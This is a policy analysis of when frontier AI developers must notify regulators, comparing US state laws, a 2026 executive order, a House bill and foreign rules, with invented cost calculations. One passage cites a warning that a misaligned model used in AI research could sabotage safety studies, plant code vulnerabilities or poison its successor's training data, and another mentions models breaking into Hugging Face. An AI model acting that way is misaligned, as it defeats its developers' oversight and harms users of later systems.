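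Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also lists the Illinois law among those that focus on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Neither safety frameworks nor incident reports give an authority notice of a particular forthcoming model.

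John Bailey, who wrote the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, defends this approach because he thinks AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, which makes mandatory transparency the right starting point. This is a good reason not to write technical safety requirements into a statute, but a much weaker reason to reject early notification, since a company that reports its planned compute can still build the model as it likes.

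Reports to a single state also leave the others uninformed. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. All three laws anticipate federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer can meet some of its state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards.

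California may soon tighten its law. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, an emergency power to shut AI down, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. Officials can shut down only the models they know about, so the proposal could lead the state to reconsider early notice, which it set aside after SB 1047.

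### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) gives its title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

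The order applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by what they can do. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and set the threshold for coverage. The Director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on each model, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

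A developer can compare its planned compute with a published figure, but it cannot run a classified test on its own, so the order provides for consultation. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that, under a voluntary framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing will be covered. The order does not tie this consultation to a stage of development, so a company could start it before training, though the government would then have only forecasts to assess.

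The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. PBS described the period as up to a month before public release, but the wording quoted by the law firms refers to the release to partners, which may come much earlier. If partners receive a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January, 61 days before the public. A period counted from public release would never have begun for Claude Mythos Preview, which had no general release.

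Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could join the framework, give the government its model two days before the partners receive it, and still comply. Press reports had put the period in an earlier draft at 90 days. The shorter period matters most for tests that take weeks to prepare and run. Even with 90 days, the government would have received a model whose main training was probably complete. It could still have influenced the safeguards and the choice of partners, and used the time to repair software the model could attack.

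Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a passage that rules out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. A duty to notify is none of these. The passage also limits only what officials may do under the order, so Congress could still require notice or even a licence by law. But nothing in the framework obliges a company to tell the government about a model.

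Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access. A developer that wants to sell to federal agencies, or fears stricter rules, has reasons to cooperate that are not in the order.

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the framework, and they have not published it. The order therefore remains the best public guide to the terms. It does not specify how a developer should request a decision, how quickly the agencies must reply, or what happens if testers find a serious problem on the last day. There is also no public record of which models have gone through the process since August. A company's announcement that it gave the government early access would not show whether it used this framework or a separate testing agreement. For now, the American access period is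 not evidence that a month before release is long enough.

### Bills in Congress

The leading House bill would make some of this information compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. They then introduced H.R. 9925, which covers only the most advanced models, on 23 July 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and contains several duties that begin at different times.

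Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or at deployment. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a release to a few partners would usually count. If the developer had to keep such a release confidential for security reasons, it could postpone publication, but it would have to send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no later than the release. The government would therefore know about a confidential release by the time it happened, which public reporting alone would not ensure.

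Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they agreed on a different schedule. All developers would report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Under the bill, a large developer also could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer would therefore have to file before training, but the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons. It does not cover models or computing plans, and the company would normally renew it once a year, however many models it trained.

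A newcomer might even finish training its first model before filing. Once the system is running, a company has 90 days to file after it first qualifies as a large developer, which requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The bill counts companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company that already meets the financial tests might therefore qualify either when training starts or when the model passes that threshold. For a 90-day run, the first reading makes the statement due as the run ends. The second makes it due about a month later, because training at 4 × 10^19 operations per second takes 29 days to pass the threshold.

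The largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. The organisation would have access to unredacted records and report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. It would probably know about large training runs in advance and could mention them, but the bill does not require it to announce each one.

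This fits awkwardly with the bill's emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal possible. An assessor that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. If a company were too small to need an assessor, the Secretary could halt its training run but would have no routine way of learning that the run was under way.

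The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. This would change little about when large developers must report, because the federal bill copies California's report at deployment and its quarterly schedule for internal use. But it would prevent a state from trying an earlier duty like the one in SB 1047.

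The bill has moved slowly. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in August for a September committee session and for new language on containing models, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. As of 17 September, none of the eleven bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor.

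Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. The question of how far federal law should override state law may decide whether any federal duty to notify passes, though it is separate from the question of when notice should be due.

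### China and South Korea

China's rule applies to generative AI services offered to the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies complete the filing before launch, submitting information about training data and the results of content tests. The authorities can hold the service back, so the procedure resembles approval more than notification.

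China's filing rule has no compute threshold. The measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a small chatbot may need a filing while a far more powerful model that its developer uses only internally does not. This rule suits a regulator mainly concerned with what the public will read, but it gives no warning of risks that arise during training or internal use.

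South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold that an implementing decree sets at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, with further conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its lifecycle and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A planned run does not trigger the duty, because the threshold counts compute a system has already accumulated and the law has no equivalent of the EU clause about knowing in advance that a model will reach the threshold.

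### The rules by triggering event

The table arranges the rules roughly from the earliest event to the latest. Some appear more than once because they contain several duties.

| Event that starts the duty | Rule | What the developer provides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to train with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a very large cluster, within six months | US Commerce Department proposal | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions | Never took effect |
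| Knowledge that training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 52 | Compute estimate | In force |
| Approaching start of initial training | California's SB 1047 | Safety protocol | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Company qualifies as a large developer | New York's RAISE Act; FRONTIER Act | Company's identity and owners | New York from January 2027; federal bill pending |
| System accumulates 10^26 operations of training compute and meets further conditions | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results of risk management | In force |
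| Developer chooses to consult on a model under development | US order of June 2026 | Information for a decision on coverage | Voluntary |
| Internal use, normally every three months | California's SB 53; RAISE Act; FRONTIER Act | Summary of risk assessments | California in force; New York from January 2027; federal bill pending |
| Planned release to trusted partners | US order of June 2026 | Access to the model for up to 30 days beforehand | Voluntary |
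| Deployment to third parties | SB 53; RAISE Act; FRONTIER Act | Public report on the model | California in force; New York from January 2027; federal bill pending |
| Launch of a public service | China's generative AI measures | Security assessment and filing | In force |

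## The arguments for early and late notification

People who favour early notification mainly want the regulator to have time to act before a model can cause harm, while those who favour late notification want the regulator to have facts about the model before acting. Developers also have other reasons to prefer late notification, including protecting secrets and reducing paperwork.

### Time to prepare

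An authority that plans to test a model needs experts, test questions and secure computers. It can arrange much of this without seeing the model if it knows roughly when the model will arrive and how large it will be. McKernon and colleagues describe being able to prepare early as the main benefit of early registration.

Governments and companies disagree about how long a review takes. The US administration wanted to see models 90 days before release and the industry reportedly wanted 14, before the executive order of June 2026 settled on 30, according to SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks were among those who opposed the 90-day draft and that OpenAI supported it. Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian told SC Media that 30 days was enough because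 the risks fall into known categories and the tests are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. A Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before it enters commerce (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*).

All these periods concern access to a finished model. A short notice months earlier could make a short access period workable, because the authority could have its staff and tests ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must evaluate models before release, but developers may release them anyway if the Center misses its deadline. The requirement therefore guarantees an evaluation only if the Center can keep up with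 every release. Suppose it has two teams and each review occupies one team for the whole period. If three developers submit models in the same week, one model goes out untested. Notices at the planning stage would have shown the clash in time to hire or borrow a third team.

### Theft and internal use

Some harms can occur before release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment, which is too late if someone can steal the model first. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A data centre can't quickly raise its security by a level or two, so an authority that wants better protection has to know about a training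 run before there are weights to steal.

A model in internal use can also do damage. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model working on AI research could manipulate safety studies, put vulnerabilities into code or poison its successor's training data. Interest in this stage has grown recently. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to tell Washington how they use AI to develop new models. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Sacks, now a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Both statements appear in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft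 leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report.

Theft and internal use are both reasons to notify regulators before release, but theft justifies earlier notice. To supervise internal use, an authority could wait until the developer has a working model, as long as it is notified before staff start relying on the model.

One industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, replies that companies signing the EU's code already commit to applying their safety frameworks throughout development, and that this should be enough. That may be true for a careful company, but an authority cannot check whether a company is following its framework during a training run it doesn't know about.

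### Influence while plans can still change

Before training, a developer can change a model's data or design by revising a plan, but afterwards it might have to train the model again. Repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million at the price Heim and Koessler assume. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models much as the US approves new aircraft, would have developers consult the regulator informally while a project is still an idea. They would discuss which planned features and capabilities the developers could later show to be safe.

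After a notice, the authority can ask questions, warn the developer and prepare to use any further powers the law gives it. But if the notice gives only a compute figure, the authority has little basis for asking the developer to redesign the model. The chance to influence development is therefore a weaker argument for early notice than time to prepare or the risk of theft, unless the developer must also submit a fairly detailed plan.

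### Unreliable information

A more detailed plan would contain more guesses. McKernon and colleagues point out that developers cannot assess a model's capabilities early on or say how much compute they will use for fine-tuning. *Key Considerations* makes the same objection to the third draft of the EU's code. Four weeks after notification, and in most cases before training had finished, companies would have had to submit capability forecasts, possible systemic risks and plans for assessing and reducing them. The submission called the likely result "premature, incomplete, and misleading" and preferred a report when the model goes on the market. The final code is close to this, since it leaves each model's results to the Model Report.

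This is a good argument against requiring forecasts early, but not against requiring an early notice that contains only compute and dates, which the developer knows.

*Certified Safe* proposes keeping the forecasts and giving developers reasons to make them honestly. Developers would predict test scores at several points during training, each with a range of error, and the regulator would set security requirements based on these predictions. A developer whose predictions were too high would pay for unnecessary precautions, while one whose predictions were too low would risk a pause in training or closer scrutiny. These incentives discourage deliberate misstatement, but honest forecasts can still be wrong, and forecasting a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack may be much harder than forecasting its score on a school science test.

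### Models that never appear

McKernon and colleagues also object that models go through many rounds of development without reaching the public. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which was a family of eight models at publication. OpenAI deployed only some of them. By 2024, at least fifty models could have been called GPT-3. A separate notice for each would have been a nuisance for everyone, especially a laboratory trying out new designs.

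A compute threshold removes most of this problem. Meta's small experimental models for Llama 3 used at most a thousandth of the EU's threshold. The EU also treats a model and the same developer's later versions of it as one model, and McKernon and colleagues would let developers register a family of models together. Belfield expected only a few companies to attempt the largest runs, each once or twice a year. At two runs each, ten companies would send 20 notices a year.

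Some large training runs never lead to a public release because companies cancel them, merge them or keep the models for internal use. However common these runs are, a filing about one isn't wasted for that reason alone. If the developer finished training, it has weights that someone could steal and a model that its staff could use.

### Trade secrets and paperwork

An early notice is more sensitive than a late one because competitors could still react to it. Charnock and colleagues would limit public disclosure to summaries or relative figures, because if a company revealed that it was moving much of its compute to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), commenting on the Commerce Department's proposal for quarterly reports, asked for secure storage and exemption from freedom-of-information requests, but it did not ask for later notice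 on confidentiality grounds. Officials could still leak a notice or lose it to hackers, which is a reason to keep it short. A compute estimate reveals the scale of a project but not its methods.

The Chamber complained mainly about the amount of work, which its members thought would exceed the department's estimate of about 330 hours a year for each company because engineers, testers, business forecasters and lawyers would all have to contribute. At an assumed $200 an hour, 330 hours would cost $66,000, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the cost of a $70 million training run. Even ten times as many hours would cost about 1 per cent. The work would be a greater burden for a small company near the threshold, or for a team that revises its plans every few weeks and has to report each revision.

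The Chamber wanted annual reports instead. If each report still covered only the following six months, a January report would cover plans up to July. A company could start a training run in August and finish it in November without telling the government until the next January. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, worried in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that even quarterly reports would miss sudden breakthroughs, and suggested extra reports between the fixed dates. The Future of Life Institute (2024) wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it.

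Requiring companies to file only when something changes would answer much of both criticisms. Some in the industry have asked for something close to this. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another submission on the EU's code, opposed reports every six months and proposed updates only after a major shift in a model's risks.

Most industry submissions address the compute threshold rather than the date of notification. The Commerce Department had expressly invited comments on how often companies should report, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024). Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using compute to decide which models to cover. BSA (2025), a software association, called the EU's threshold arbitrary, and AFME, a banking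 association, criticized the use of compute as the sole criterion in its *Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general-purpose AI rules*. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Ten associations complained of "complex notification and reporting requirements" in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, but they did not propose a different date either. A higher threshold would mean fewer notices at every stage, so these submissions do little to settle when developers should notify regulators.

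### Three proposals

McKernon and colleagues chose registration before public deployment because the information is accurate by then and release gives many outsiders their first chance to misuse a model. They accept that a model can cause harm earlier, through theft or loss of control during testing. In the long term they want regulators to have insight into models during development, as in some other industries, but they think this would require much more government infrastructure and cooperation from developers.

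Belfield would first require developers to notify the regulator of planned training runs. As models became more dangerous, developers would also have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need the regulator's approval. Belfield would tighten security requirements and pre-release tests at the same time.

*Certified Safe* describes approval in the most detail. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 FLOP would apply for a training authorisation. The application would cover the model's design and data, a training timetable, predicted test scores, safety measures and the security of the data centre. During training, the regulator would list what the developer had to demonstrate before deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to demonstrate it. The regulator would then check the results and set conditions for use. But *Certified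 Safe* says a first version of the scheme might require approval only before a model goes on the market, and approval before training could be added once theft becomes a greater danger.

McKernon and colleagues would start with notification at release and move it earlier, whereas Belfield would start before training and ask for more over time. They disagree less than it appears because they propose different documents. McKernon and colleagues' registry entry includes test results, while Belfield's first step is only a notice.

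Belfield's sequence helps explain why developers might resist filing even a short notice. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but Belfield expects notice to lead to stricter rules. A legislature could reduce this worry by stating, as Trump's order does for its own framework, that the duty creates no licence or approval requirement, though a later legislature could still add one.

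### Comparing the stages

A rough calculation can show how these considerations interact:

useful notices = number of notices × share that warrant action × reliability × chance that lead time exceeds review time

Reliability here means the chance that a notice is accurate enough for the authority to choose the right action. The number of useful notices can then be weighed against the hours that developers and officials spend on them.

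The figures in this example are invented. In one year, developers plan 20 large models, start training 14, finish 10 and release 6. Five of the finished models warrant action: three released models and two kept for internal use. No model abandoned before the end of training warrants action. Each review takes two months.

| Notice due at | Notices | Share that warrant action | Reliability | Chance of enough time | Useful notices | Hours per notice | Hours per useful notice |
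|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 25% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 40 | 444 |
| Start of training | 14 | 36% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 40 | 280 |
| End of training | 10 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 120 | 600 |
| Release | 6 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 120 | 1,333 |

If developers notify the regulator at planning, 14 of the 20 filings concern models that are never released to the public. Developers still finish four of those 14 models, and two of the four warrant action. A regulator notified only at release would not learn of any of the four.

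Cancelled plans affect only the time that planning notices take. If developers planned 40 models and still trained the same 14, the notices would be just as useful in total, but each useful notice would take 889 hours instead of 444. An authority can therefore tolerate a high rate of cancellation if the notices are short.

Faster reviews strengthen the case for later notice. Suppose a review takes two weeks, and the chance of having enough time for it rises to 1.0 at planning and at the start of training, 0.9 at the end of training and 0.8 at release. The number of useful notices is then 2.0 at planning, 2.5 at the start of training, 3.6 at the end of training and 2.2 at release. Notice at release is now more useful than notice at planning, but still much less useful than notice at the end of training, because it misses the two internal models.

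Reliability also depends on what the authority wants to do. A compute estimate may be almost enough to decide whether a data centre needs better security. If reliability for that purpose were 0.9, planning notices would yield 4.1 useful cases instead of 1.8. For deciding which safeguards a model needs against misuse, reliability at the planning stage might be only 0.2, and the yield would fall to 0.9 useful cases.

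The formula gives every useful notice equal weight, although one stolen model could matter more than all the others together. It also treats the factors as independent, when the most unusual models are probably both the hardest to forecast and the slowest to review.

### Staged notification

Since an authority needs different facts for different decisions, a law can require developers to report each fact when they have it. Under staged notification, the developer sends a short notice at the planning stage with its compute estimate, the expected training dates and the chips' location. It confirms when training has started, adds test results before internal use and again before release, and tells the authority if it cancels the model.

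The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal partly took this approach, since companies would have filed a short notice and then answered any follow-up questions. They would have had seven days to answer, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

In the invented example, a planning notice without capability forecasts might take 10 hours. Twenty such notices and ten full reports at the end of training would take 1,400 hours, about 17 per cent more than the 1,200 hours for the full reports alone. Confirmations and later updates would add a little more. With the notices, the authority would learn of every run before it began.

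The law has to specify which changes require an update. If it requires too many updates, developers will file constantly, and if it requires too few, the authority will rely on outdated plans. McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring a complete new entry when a version exceeds the most capable earlier one by, for example, 20 per cent in size, compute or data. A developer could stay under this limit by increasing compute by 19 per cent at a time. Four such steps would double the compute without a complete new entry, unless the paper's time limits required one first. Measuring growth from the last complete entry, instead of from the last version, would close this gap.

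### Splitting runs and understating estimates

Because early notice relies on the developer's own compute estimate, a developer could avoid it by dividing its training into pieces that each fall below the threshold. The EU's rule prevents the simplest version of this by counting cumulative compute. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, also does so by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to that of the original run.

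Other methods reduce the compute that training actually uses. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a developer can save 20 to 76 per cent of the compute by training a smaller model and then enlarging it. A model that would need 4 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch could then take as little as 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. Training a model to imitate an existing one can cut compute to as little as a tenth. A developer can also reach similar performance with about a hundredth of the training compute by giving the finished model 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer.

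Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to allow for these savings when they apply a threshold. This would be difficult before training, because the savings vary and a developer may decide only later how long its model will spend on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) still lists the same methods as ways around training-compute thresholds. An advantage of notice at release is that a law can base it on measured capabilities, and a capable model will score well however its developer trained it.

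A developer can also choose a low estimate within the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission allows. A company that privately expected 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could record an estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 and send no notice until after the total had passed the threshold. On the cluster of 100,000 chips considered earlier, the whole run would take three and a half days, so training would finish well before the two-week deadline. *Certified Safe* proposes a flexible threshold that would let the regulator look at models planned slightly below it, but this helps only if developers report those models too.

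If notification is due at release, a developer can avoid it without misstating anything, by keeping the model for internal use or describing wide access as a limited test. *Certified Safe* lists covert internal deployment among the main difficulties of enforcement. But anyone can see a public release, so an authority will easily notice if the developer failed to give notice. Staged notification gives the authority a series of figures to compare. If a company says it plans to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and later reports 3 × 10^25, the authority can ask what changed.

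### Checking reported compute

Authorities mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of verifying these figures or confirming that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Ansari assessed 20 possible mechanisms, some of which an authority could use now.

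Companies that rent out chips already keep billing records showing how many chips a customer used and for how long. Those records do not cover chips that a developer owns, and a customer can spread its work over several suppliers so that none sees the total. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. Even that accuracy produces many false alarms when training is rare. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were AI training and the software was right 95 per cent of the time about each kind of job, it would find 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 others. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works against developers who disguise their training.

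Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as a climate simulation. Counters built into the chips would be more exact, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. Belfield describes a cheaper method: an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

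All of these methods measure computing that is under way or finished, so they cannot verify a plan. To check planning notices, an authority would have to compare them with chip orders, data-centre capacity and rental contracts. If a company had just rented 100,000 chips for three months but reported no large run, the authority could ask it to explain why. Employees are another source of information, since many people work on a large run and would know if the company had hidden it. IAPS recommended giving them a way to report directly to the government, and *Certified Safe* calls for stronger legal protection for those who do.

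## How many planned models are abandoned or never released

If developers had to notify an authority at the planning stage, some notices would concern models that never appear. The number would depend on attrition, the share of planned models that developers cancel, merge into others or never release. No one outside the companies knows this share for large AI models. Developers publish no register of planned training runs, and there appears to be no public count or estimate of abandoned runs. Outsiders can use early filings to estimate attrition in the drug and chemical industries, but they can't do the same for AI because the EU's AI Office has not published how many notices it has received and the answers to the US government's 2024 survey are confidential.

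### Counting the models that do appear

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, but its database leaves out any model that no one has publicly revealed (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

Even released models are hard to count. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. It could not rule out 22 others, though they were probably below this level. When developers publish too little about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from test scores. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement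 Problem* (2026) examined 62 systems and found compute estimates for all 35 whose weights are public, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones.

Forecasts of future models have the same gaps. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that developers will have released between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. These 90 per cent intervals come from extrapolating trends in a database of known models. A moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, would cover 6 to 35 new models a year, with a median of 14 to 16.

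For its own forecast, Epoch AI first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment in hardware, the hardware's performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the frontier. Finally, it draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to publish that year. If recent trends continue, it projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. With recent trends, the total would be roughly 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of the range in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

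The law could cover fewer models than forecast, because neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model that a company trains and offers only elsewhere. A developer may also persuade the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. But the number could also be higher. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and its coverage gets worse the further a model's training compute is below that of the largest runs. At 10^23 FLOP it knew of at least 324 models and classed 156 of them as notable. By 2028 many models above 10^25 FLOP will be equally unremarkable. Epoch AI also counts a base model and everything built from it as one model, whereas a company that heavily modifies someone else's model may have to notify the Commission separately.

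Neither forecast includes abandoned models, which would add to the number of plans an authority receives. Epoch AI's middle forecast is that developers will release about 50 models above 10^26 FLOP during 2027. If they released half of the models they planned, they would send about 100 planning notices, and if they released only a fifth, about 250. At 10 hours for a short notice, 250 notices would take 2,500 hours, half the time the Commerce Department expected the industry to spend on its quarterly reports each year. Even if 80 per cent of planned models were never released, the notices would be manageable as long as officials did not investigate each plan.

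### Spending on experiments and final training runs

Company spending gives only indirect evidence of how many models are abandoned or never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that, or roughly 10 per cent, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

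The computing costs that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026 show a similar pattern. Final training runs made up 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. A single video model accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share, but Denain and Wu are very unsure what that model cost to train.

The OpenAI figure is also a rough estimate. Epoch AI took the company's total spending from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter of the year was a projection. In the documents, $1 billion of research computing was spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. Epoch AI also had to estimate the cost of each final run without OpenAI's internal data.

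More importantly, a share of spending is not a share of models. GPT-4.5 was the largest of the released models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The other $4.5 billion would have paid for eleven more runs of this size, or for 4,500 experiments at $1 million each. At the price Heim and Koessler assume, each experiment would use about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to reach even the EU's threshold. The spending figures are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to eleven abandoned models of this size. The true number is probably closer to zero, since developers do most of their exploring with small models, as Meta did for Llama 3, but the accounts cannot confirm this.

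Shares of spending also differ from shares of compute. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix faults or wait for the next job, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, final runs would account for 18 per cent of OpenAI's operations instead of 10. Spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025, and suggests that GPT-5 took more compute in total to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final training run took less.

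### Documented cases

The remaining evidence consists of individual models. The table groups the best-known cases by outcome and shows who is the source for that outcome.

| Outcome | Model | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled before training | No confirmed case | None |
| Stopped during training | OpenAI's internal research model, July 2026 | Developer |
| Finished but withheld | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Press reports |
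| Finished, supplied only to selected partners | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Developer |
| Released late or under another name | OpenAI's GPT-4.5; developer access to Meta's Muse Spark | Press reports and outside estimates |
| Never released, stage unclear | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | Trade press |

Companies probably do cancel some models before training, even though the first row is empty. A company that drops a plan has no product to explain and no reason to tell anyone.

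Llama 4 Behemoth is unusual among unreleased models because Meta announced it publicly. In April 2025 Meta presented it as a "teacher" for smaller models and published some of its test results, but did not release it because it was still training. Meta had never promised a release date, but *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Fortune, 2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company then postponed the release to June and later to the autumn or beyond.

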